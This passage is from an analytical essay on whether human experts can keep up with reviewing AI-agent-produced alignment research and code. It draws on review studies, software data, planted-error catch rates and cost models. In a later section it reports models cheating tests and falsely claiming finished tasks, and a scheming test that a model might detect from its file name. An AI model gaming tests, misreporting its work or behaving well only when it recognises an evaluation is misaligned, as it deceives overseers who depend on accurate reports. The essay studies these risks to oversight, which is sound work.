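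The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The human authors rejected both, scoring the one on traits 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the alarm paper. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", and any careful reader could have spotted it. His other objections required more knowledge:

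- He recognised the alarm that the agent proposed instead as either an existing method or a fraction of another one.
- He knew that the code for a rival method was public, and asked why the agent had compared its alarm with its own approximation of that method.
- He noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different statistical tests.

In Nguyen's own experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the experimental results were believable. Rerunning the experiments would probably have produced the same results, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them.

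David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on traits. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. A model could score well by learning only the vocabulary. Seeing this problem takes a sceptical reader with some training in experiments. Africa also noticed that the agent should have compared its results with a model trained on ordinary instructions, and spotting that omission takes more familiarity with the area.

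One of Africa's points depended on practical experience. The agent had failed to make its models reward hack (exploit loopholes in a score) or become emergently misaligned (behave badly more widely after training on a narrow set of harmful answers). Africa knew that both behaviours are "finicky to elicit" and blamed the failure mainly on the agent's small, home-made datasets. A reviewer who had never tried to produce these behaviours could easily have taken the failure as reassuring evidence about the models, which would be a dangerous mistake in alignment research.

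Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days per review, which they give as one reason they could study only two papers. Good work might take longer to check, because a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw but has to look for all of them before relying on it.

Bad writing also slowed the review. The first versions were so hard to read that the organisers had the agents rewrite them, and Africa still found that the prose often obscured what the agent had done. This part of review time could fall quickly if models learn to write more clearly. Reviewers would still need the knowledge that Nguyen and Africa used, though clearer writing might make the faults easier to see.

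The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. But the reviewers listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting any draft. Since both papers were bad, this does not show whether it could have recognised a good one.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But repeating the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults, and the published reviews give specific objections that other experts can check. The low scores may not last as models improve,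 and the reviews are better evidence about what a competent reviewer has to know.

### A range for alignment results

The figures below measure different things, so the table is a guide to scale more than a ranking.

| Type of result | What the check covered | Expert hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office task done by a model | Assessment of one attempt | 1.8 | GDPval |
| Journal manuscript | One reviewer's report | 5 to 8.5, self-reported | Aczel and colleagues |
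| Published journal article | All reviews, including a share of those for rejected manuscripts | About 28, calculated from estimates | Aczel and colleagues |
| Attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper | Code, execution and results, against a prepared rubric | Tens of hours | Starace and colleagues |
| AI-written paper on an open research question | Methods, novelty and whether the conclusions follow | Days | Kirgis and colleagues |

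The last row partly measures alignment research, because the paper on traits belongs to that field. The human authors chose the question because a model's persona affects, among other things, how prone the model is to reward hacking. "Days" is vague, but it means longer than the five or six hours an ordinary journal review takes.

A careful check of one empirical alignment result might reasonably take 16 to 100 hours, a range that includes the hypothetical team's 40 hours. The lower end is two working days, the shortest time that could be called "days", and the upper end is roughly the most time needed to grade a replication. Some results will fall outside this range. Checking a new run of an evaluation whose code experts have already audited might take an afternoon, while checking a safety assessment that combines dozens of results could take months.

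For a result that takes one researcher three months to produce, or 400 hours at the invented team's pace, this range limits the speed-up from automating production to between 5 and 26 times. The measurements therefore don't support the view that checking cancels most of the benefit of automation, though they suggest that work of this kind can't be sped up 100 times or more unless checking becomes much faster or experts stop checking every result.

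### The supply of people who can judge

The estimate of about 600 researchers that Transformer reports for 2025 covers all catastrophic AI risk, so fewer than that work on alignment.

Many of them may also be inexperienced. If everyone had joined the field as a beginner and nobody had left, steady growth of 29% a year would mean that about 40% of those 600 had been in it for less than two years, and only about 36%, or 215 people, for more than four. This estimate is too pessimistic in that many newcomers arrive from machine learning and can already judge an experiment. But people also leave and take their experience with them.

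Specialisation further reduces the number of people who can review the work. Seven people wrote the human paper on traits and four wrote the one on the alarm. Other specialists could have reviewed the agents' versions, but they would not have spent months working on the same question. Conferences already have this problem at a much larger scale. They use software to match papers to reviewers, and as submissions have grown, more papers have gone to people who are inexperienced or work on other topics.

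The time needed to train a reviewer depends on what the reviewer has to judge. A doctorate, the usual route to general competence in machine-learning research, takes several years, though some people become competent without one. Someone with that background might be able to audit experimental code in an unfamiliar area within weeks. Judging whether a conclusion follows is likely to take months of work on the question, if the two rejected papers are typical.

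Written instructions may not shorten this much. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, even though each rubric covered a single paper whose results were already known.

Africa and Nguyen learned what goes wrong in such experiments by doing them. If agents take over the experiments, fewer people will get that practice, and there could be fewer good reviewers just as more are needed. Laboratories might need to have people do some of the research as training, even when agents could do it faster.

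### Adding expert hours

A laboratory can get more hours of expert review by finding more experts, having its current experts spend more of their time on review, or waiting longer before it relies on the results.

Finding more people is slow. Growing at 29% a year, the field would take about nine years to expand tenfold. More funding could speed this up, because safety work is still a small fraction of AI research, which leaves many machine-learning researchers to recruit. They could soon help with code and reruns, freeing specialists for harder judgements. But newcomers have to learn from people who could otherwise be reviewing. If a recruit needs 200 hours of an expert's supervision, the laboratory first loses the time for five 40-hour checks.

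Existing experts could change how they spend their time much sooner. The average journal reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, according to Aczel and colleagues. At six hours each, that is about 28 hours, or less than 2% of a 1,600-hour working year. If all 600 researchers reviewed at that rate, they would spend a total of 17,000 hours a year on review, enough for about 425 careful checks of 40 hours each. If they spent half their time on review, they could do 12,000 checks a year.

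The real gain would be smaller, because alignment researchers already check each other's work in ways that journal figures do not count, and because many of the 600 could not judge the results. More reviewing would also take hours away from research, supervision and deciding what to study, though this loss shrinks as agents produce more of the research. Incentives are easier to fix inside a laboratory, which can make review part of the job, than in academia, where reviewers are rarely paid or formally credited. But a laboratory can make this gain only once, since experts who already spend half their time on review can at most double that time.

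Slower AI development gives the same experts more time to check the results that a laboratory relies on when deciding whether to train or release a more capable system. If the 600 researchers spent half their time on checking, each extra month would add 40,000 hours, enough for 1,000 careful checks. A delay also leaves time for work that extra staff cannot speed up much, such as repeating a long training run or learning about an unfamiliar question, and it would give recruits time to become useful.

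Delaying a decision does little to raise review coverage, the share of results that at least one person reviews, if the agents keep producing results. In six more months, the hypothetical team could make 400 more careful checks, but agents delivering 8,000 candidates a year would produce another 4,000. Waiting helps most when the laboratory first identifies the results a decision depends on, then delays the decision until experts have reviewed them.

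A laboratory that waits alone may lose ground to rivals that check less, and its careful reviews would then cover a smaller share of the systems in use. If laboratories agreed to wait, this risk would be smaller. Such an agreement would also weaken the case for rapid delegation, since Transformer gives the race between laboratories as one reason modest AI assistance to human researchers may not be enough.

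A single decision might need only a fairly short delay. If a release depended on 200 results that took 40 hours each to check, the hypothetical team could finish in three months by doing nothing else. At 100 hours each, it would need seven and a half months. If only two of the 20 researchers could judge 50 of those results, those 50 would take seven and a half months even at 40 hours each.

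## What organisations do when output exceeds review capacity

Recruiting reviewers is slow and waiting for them holds up work, so an organisation with more output than its experts can check may check less of it. The best measurements of this come from software, where companies record every change and who reviewed it. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared codebase.

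Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, says this system worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Agents now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much its developers could use AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

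To estimate the effect of AI on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. Because developers started at different times, He and colleagues could also compare each one with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or pressure from the new target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times what it would have been without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and two more cautious versions of the comparison did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

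The figures on review come from a simpler method, which tracks the whole company over time with no comparison group, so they can't prove that AI caused the changes. AI is the obvious explanation, though, because the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

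Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, these percentages don't show how much work the reviewers were doing. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests and assuming that all the figures refer to the same two periods.

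| Human review | Before (100 pull requests) | After (310 pull requests) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Of the 210 additional pull requests, 184 got either a silent approval or no human review. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. But if reviewers had kept reading as carefully as before, their comments would probably have grown along with their approvals.

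Pull requests also queued for review at the company, as the arithmetic of review predicts. Before the surge, 90% of those that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the 90% time peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed human review. The company got through its backlog this way, although its reviewers were no faster than before. Late in the period, it began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

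### Whether the quality of the code fell

He and colleagues found little evidence that thinner review had let more faults through. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers who merged an AI-labelled change were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but their chance of opening a new feature rose by about as much. This suggests that they were more active in general and had no unusual need to fix their own work.

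This is evidence that skipping human review does not quickly ruin software, but reverts capture only some problems. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a fault soon afterwards and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. They do not revert a security hole that nobody has found, or code that works today but that nobody will understand next year. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low.

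Growth in output can also hide a growing number of faults. The estimated number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, but total pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. The company's AI label may also have been applied mostly to safer changes.

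The extra code may also be worth less than its volume suggests. He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger than before and leaned towards new features and bug fixes, so developers were probably not just padding the count. But they acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. Useful code may also reach users only a little sooner. If writing code were a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before, tripling the speed of coding would make releases only about 1.3 times as fast. Review could slow releases, as could testing and design.

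### Review in open-source AI projects

The company in He and colleagues' study was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public code closer to AI research in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They used data on 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before agents were widely used, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

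Bodkin and colleagues identified AI-written changes by the traces some tools leave, such as a signature in the code's history or an account belonging to an agent. By the second quarter of 2026, they could detect AI in 17% of pull requests. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace and some projects erase the traces when they merge a change. The group without detected AI therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

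They separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. They did not check whether these accounts used AI.

| Pull requests | Human review coverage, early 2024 | Human review coverage, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
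| AI detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Review coverage of ordinary pull requests hardly changed. Coverage of AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors, so a few repositories with very many pull requests may account for it. The sharp fall for high-volume accounts also depends on the sample. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, close to the level of early 2024.

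The fall in comments looks more robust, since it appears in every group with an earlier figure for comparison and in the repositories that stayed active. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but part of the fall comes from pull requests getting longer. Their monthly figures imply that reviewed pull requests without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Comments therefore fell by roughly a quarter per pull request, compared with more than half per line.

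Which figure matters more depends on what the extra lines contain. The counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, a reviewer who makes slightly fewer comments on a much longer change is probably examining each part less closely.

Scrutiny decreased in both studies, but in different ways. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that no person reviewed rose to about a third. In the open-source projects, reviewers still opened most ordinary changes but wrote less about each line. An organisation that tracks only the share of changes reviewed would miss this second kind of decrease.

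### What people at the AI laboratories report

AI laboratories publish less about review than about output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. It links the growth in code to Amdahl's law and writes that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic does not say how many hours people spend on review or what share of changes they read.

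The surplus extends beyond code. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. A security project using the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks. The slow part of cyber defence was now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

Some OpenAI staff describe a larger change in their own habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon, who thinks there is no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. Roon says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

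These are personal remarks by two people and do not establish how common the habit is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work, but these do not establish it either, because someone can step in when the output looks wrong without reading the code behind it. Bodkin and colleagues found no laboratory that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. They propose testing this directly, in audits where researchers have to explain their work.

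They also argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The laboratories' statements fit this view, at least for code. Anthropic describes a problem of quantity, and roon describes people giving up a kind of reading they were doing until recently.

### Why skipping the check can pay

A firm need not be careless to use work that nobody has checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the decision by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the output. The cost of automation is

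c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

where H is the complexity of the task, K_C is computing power, and A and K_IP are the public and private knowledge that the AI system can draw on. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of verification is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the truth about the output emerges, and S is the expert's experience. Computing power does not appear in this formula, so automation gets cheaper as computing power grows while verification does not. More experienced experts check faster, but they also cost more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

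In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is lower than the wage it would otherwise pay. It verifies the output only when the cost of verification, c_H, is below B, the most it is willing to spend on a check. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the "Runaway Risk Zone", which expands as automation costs fall. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms have a reason to use AI for these tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

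The invented team of 20 researchers illustrates the incentive to skip checks. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour check costs the team $4,000. Suppose one result in ten is flawed, and relying on a flawed result costs the team $5,000 and everyone else $50,000. Skipping the check saves the team $4,000 and costs it $500 on average, so the team comes out ahead. Everyone else loses $5,000 on average. If the check would catch any flaw, it would prevent an average combined loss of $5,500, which is more than the $4,000 it costs.

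B would be higher if a laboratory cared about harm to others, or if regulators or insurers made it pay for that harm. But the example does not depend on anyone being reckless, and competition between laboratories would strengthen the incentive.

The model is less convincing as a forecast. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that computing power does not reduce the cost of verification. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing agents could lower that cost. AI systems might also do some of the checking, although Catalini and colleagues warn that a system and its AI checker may share the same blind spots. The model also treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output, which seems too harsh for software. The company in He and colleagues' study merged a lot of code that no person had reviewed, and nothing in the data suggests that this code was worthless.

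The account of incentives fits the company better. The company's target rewarded merged pull requests, which people could count every month, but not review. The share of changes that people reviewed could fall without anyone deciding that it should, because a faster route existed and the main measure of success did not distinguish it from the slower one.

### The case for ending human code review

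Some software researchers would see the company's experience as progress. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now read, write, test and repair software well enough that quality control no longer requires traditional human review. Human inspection has been the main check on software quality since Fagan formalised it in 1976. According to the software blogger Crosley's summary in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Monperrus's argument is that it is a dead end to have agents write code that people must review.

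This challenges the first premise of the review-capacity argument, that experts must check a result carefully before anyone relies on it. If Monperrus is right about code, a shortage of human reviewers is a reason to stop requiring human review.

Some evidence supports this. Even before the surge in output, people at He and colleagues' company approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so the old system was less thorough than its 89% coverage suggests. The revert rate was also low afterwards, as one would expect if AI reviewers were an adequate substitute. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai.

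Osmani points out that, as well as finding bugs, engineers who reviewed each other's changes learned how the whole system fitted together. Somebody needs that knowledge when something breaks. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Even if an AI reviewer caught every bug in a change, the people responsible for it might be unable to explain what it does.

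Crosley accepts that a group of agents can take over the line-by-line search for defects, but thinks review itself is still needed. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence on ordinary software. People can probably stop reading many routine changes if somebody still understands the system and decides which changes are routine. Bodkin and colleagues are stricter about AI development. They argue that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the work, and that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that such review is adequate.

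### From code to alignment results

Much of alignment research is code, so some of this experience applies directly. An agent can test whether an evaluation script crashes, loads the right dataset or computes an average correctly. If AI reviewers handle those checks well, experts can spend their time on other work.

Tests are less useful for checking what the code measures. Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes on the one with the best combined score for accuracy and safety. When a training run stops early, the program fills in any missing measurements with the median from the completed runs. An unfinished model can therefore beat finished ones partly because it received a median score for a safety check that was never run. In the example, people had reviewed every pull request and the automatic tests had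 all passed, but the team leader wrongly believed that the program excluded unfinished runs.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in alignment research than in software development. A software company can often revert a bad change within minutes, but a laboratory may already have acted on a flawed alignment result. Bodkin and colleagues note that removing a flaw from a trained model can require expensive retraining, and that the laboratory may never detect the flaw.

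In Catalini and colleagues' formula, this difference appears in t, the time before the truth is known. Some coding errors show up in milliseconds, when the program fails to compile. An error in a safety assessment might stay hidden until a deployed model causes the harm the assessment was meant to prevent. The low revert rate is therefore the software finding that applies least well to alignment research. A laboratory whose review had become inadequate would not see regular failures from which it could tell that it should slow down.

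The way people respond to overload probably carries over better to alignment research, because researchers there have the same limited hours and many of the same deadlines. If a decision to release a model depended on 200 results, and people reviewed them as they reviewed code at He and colleagues' company in 2026, they would comment on 42, approve 94 without comment and never look at the other 64.

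Those numbers may be too pessimistic. The median pull request at the company in April 2026 was only 61 lines long, and a researcher is more likely to open a finding that could decide whether a model is released than a small code change. Alignment researchers also know that mistakes could be serious. But research may also need more review than a 61-line change, which it may be reasonable to approve without comment. The two rejected papers described earlier show how much an expert can find to say about a single piece of research.

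A laboratory could find out how its own reviewers are responding to rising output only if it keeps records of their work. The software at the company studied by He and colleagues logged every review, comment and approval, which allowed them to measure the decline in human review. Research findings often circulate in documents and conversations that are not logged this way. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. For an alignment team, that would mean recording who examined each result, what they checked and how long it took, before results arrive faster than anyone can read them.

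## What faster checking misses

Shorter reviews would be an easy way to relieve overloaded reviewers if they still caught most of the flaws. A review's catch rate is the share of flawed results that it identifies as flawed. This rate is hard to measure on ordinary work because nobody can count the flaws that everyone missed. Researchers therefore plant errors or wait to see which defects turn up later.

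### Planted errors in journal papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and got 221 reports back. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. No one spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey. Knowing who had written the paper or having to sign the report made no significant difference. One group did not know they were in a study, so artificial conditions probably don't explain the low figure.

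In a larger trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, were randomly assigned to a day of training, a self-study package or no training. They reviewed three papers, one before the training and two after. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers.

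Training helped a little. On the second paper, trained reviewers found about three major errors and untrained reviewers found 2.13, but six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers 109. So expert reviewers caught roughly three in ten of the major errors in just under two hours.

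The true figure could be somewhat higher, since these reviewers knew they were in a study and some may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. Most also reached the right verdict, and even without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper.

But a paper with nine major errors is easier to reject than a paper with one. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting each error, independently, the chance of spotting at least one of nine is 96%. An alignment result that fails because of a single bad metric is closer to the paper with one error, so the rejection rates in this trial probably overstate how often a quick review would stop it.

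Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a standard fault that anyone trained in clinical trials knows to look for. They were worse at catching errors about the study's context. This fits the Erdős problems, where the specialists also spent most of their time on questions of context.

A checklist can make up for a reviewer's inexperience when the questions are narrow. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 manuscripts and 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Using an online checklist, they correctly judged an average of 6.39 out of nine points about how a manuscript reported its trial, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. These questions are fairly clear-cut, though, and a manuscript can report everything the checklist asks for while its conclusion is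 still wrong.

### Reading speed and software defects

The journal trials did not vary how long people read, so they provide little evidence about how much an extra hour of reading helps. Software engineers have better data on this because they can count the lines a reviewer reads in an hour.

One organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) used two kinds of review. Developers went over their own code at more than 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. The difference can't be attributed to speed alone, since a colleague may notice things that the developer has stopped seeing.

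Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, come closer to isolating the effect of review speed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had all reviewed their own work. After they adjusted for each developer's ability, speed still had a significant effect on the share of defects removed in review. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

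The results from NASA are more mixed. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) uses data on 2,529 inspections, in which a team goes through a document or program together. Inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, and the others found 6.5. But this gap came from inspections before 1995. In later inspections the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, although only 23 of those inspections kept to the recommended pace.

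Shull and Seaman also found that inspections at the recommended pace caught more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. One would expect this if reviewers find the easy defects early and then spend longer on each of the rest. A manager who judges reviewers by defects found per hour will conclude that they should read faster, and they will then find more defects per hour but miss more per page.

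These studies describe slow, line-by-line inspection, which is more thorough than most modern code review. Monperrus cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep faults of logic. The reviews were mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The 68% catch rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to ordinary pull request approvals.

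A quick look may miss even the worst errors. People often check a spreadsheet by asking a colleague whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence that this catches the worst errors, and the limited research available to him suggested that people are poor at recognising even serious ones.

Adding reviewers helps, but less than it would if their chances of catching each error were independent. In one code-inspection experiment that Panko describes, individuals caught 23% of planted errors and teams of three caught 44%, where independence would give 54%. In his own spreadsheet experiment, individuals caught 63% and teams of three caught 83%, where independence would give 95%. This is probably because some errors are hard for everybody to catch, so a second reader often misses what the first one missed. The first reader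 would probably often miss the same errors again in a second hour of checking.

### Trust in machines and pressure of work

All of these reviewers were checking work by people. When the work comes from a machine, reviewers may catch an even smaller share of errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Panko cites a 2005 study by Galletta and colleagues in which students wrote with or without a grammar checker. Those with the checker made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

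Workload could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn about hurried reviewers, citing Goddard and colleagues' 2012 work on automation bias. That work is much older than the agents whose findings laboratories now want to check, so it is evidence about people's habits with machines in general.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and on 2,590 survey responses collected in July and August 2026. Developers reported that AI-assisted code had made review more burdensome because changes were larger and more numerous and their authors took less responsibility for them. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

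In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This could be good, because if tools deal with the small faults, people can think about whether a change solves the right problem, and 56% said they now put more effort into that. But some of the shift happened because reviewers no longer had time to read everything. It is hard to separate these two reasons with a survey, and Newman and colleagues didn't test how many defects the reviewers missed.

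### The invented team at two speeds

The invented team of 20 researchers shows how much depends on the catch rate. Suppose that a reviewer who spends t hours on a flawed result has this chance of catching the flaw:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−t/20)

This is the search formula Lijo used, with an average of 20 hours to find a flaw. A 4-hour review catches 18% of flawed results and a 40-hour review catches 86%. Suppose also that 20% of the agents' results are flawed and that reviewers never reject a sound one. The team spends all its 32,000 hours on review in both cases.

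| The invented team, one year | 40-hour reviews | 4-hour reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Results reviewed | 800 | 8,000 |
| Flawed results caught | 138 | 290 |
| Results accepted | 662 | 7,710 |
| Sound results among those accepted | 640 | 6,400 |
| Flawed results among those accepted | 22 | 1,310 |
| Flawed share of accepted results | 3.3% | 17% |
| Chance that ten accepted results are all sound | 72% | 16% |

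The quick reviews catch twice as many flaws for the same hours, and the team ends the year with ten times as many sound results. But nobody knows which results are sound. A year of 4-hour reviews has raised the chance that an accepted result is sound by three percentage points, from 80% before review to 83% after.

A quick check that misses some errors may be fine for exploration. A researcher who follows up a false lead loses some time, and the follow-up work will often expose the mistake. The quick check of the Erdős answers worked roughly this way. About half of the answers that passed it were wrong or beside the point. That error rate is very good for choosing what to read next, though it would be much too high for a list of theorems.

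A safety assessment may depend on many results all being sound. If it rests on ten accepted results whose flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is about 72% after careful reviews, 16% after quick ones, and 11% with no review.

I would not want to release a dangerous system on a 72% chance either.

Raising it to 90% would take about 63 hours per result, or 630 hours for all ten. That is 2% of the hypothetical team's year, so the team has time to apply the careful standard to ten results, provided it knows which ten the assessment depends on.

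The chances depend heavily on whether the results are independent. If all ten used the same faulty dataset, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chances would be about 97% and 83%. Those figures look better, but the team would have only one piece of evidence when it thought it had ten.

The 20 hours in the formula is invented too. *BMJ* reviewers found about three in ten planted errors in just under two hours, which would fit an average of about 5 hours to find an error. At that rate, a 4-hour review would catch 55% of flawed results, and there would be a 34% chance that ten accepted results were all sound. This is still far too low for a safety assessment. The *BMJ* errors were also in the text of the papers, whereas a flaw in an alignment experiment may be in the code or data, where it probably takes longer to find.

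Real reviewers also reject some sound work, which the example leaves out. The team would lose some good results this way, but those rejections would not help anyone tell which accepted results are flawed.

Lower review standards may suit exploration, but they do not suit a safety assessment, and the two are hard to keep apart in practice. Someone may accept a result after four hours of checking because it is only a lead, and a colleague may cite it six months later as a finding. A team that uses both standards needs to record which one it applied to each result.

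### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Reviewers may miss some flaws no matter how long they look. Suppose the invented team's reviewers can never detect a quarter of the flaws. After 40-hour reviews, the chance that ten accepted results are all sound would then be 43% instead of 72%, and longer reviews could not raise it above 55%.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more of these hidden flaws in research by AI than in research by humans. For example, they expect training on human approval to leave behind the errors that reviewers miss.

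The effect on safety depends on whether training removes the visible errors or disguises them. In the invented team, the quarter of flaws that reviewers can't see amounts to 5% of all results. If training removed every visible flaw and left only this 5%, human review would catch nothing, but the chance that ten results were all sound would be 60%, which is higher than before. If training instead taught the agents to disguise every flaw, 20% of results would still be wrong, no reviewer would notice, and that chance would be 11%.

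Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect from how training works and cite no experiment that measures it in research. They do cite evidence that models misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers could count only the cases they caught, so these figures show that models sometimes pass off failure as success, but not how often this gets past a careful reviewer.

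Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it, even though fixing it takes seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give the test away through details that no reviewer would check.

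Some evidence suggests that models can pick up such clues, but the claim that reviewers miss strange mistakes more often than ordinary ones is conjecture. Strangeness could even make a mistake easier to notice, as it did with the sweeping conclusion in the agent's alarm paper. Reviewers can also learn, since a team that has seen one revealing file name will check the others. Unfamiliar mistakes should therefore be most dangerous when each new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

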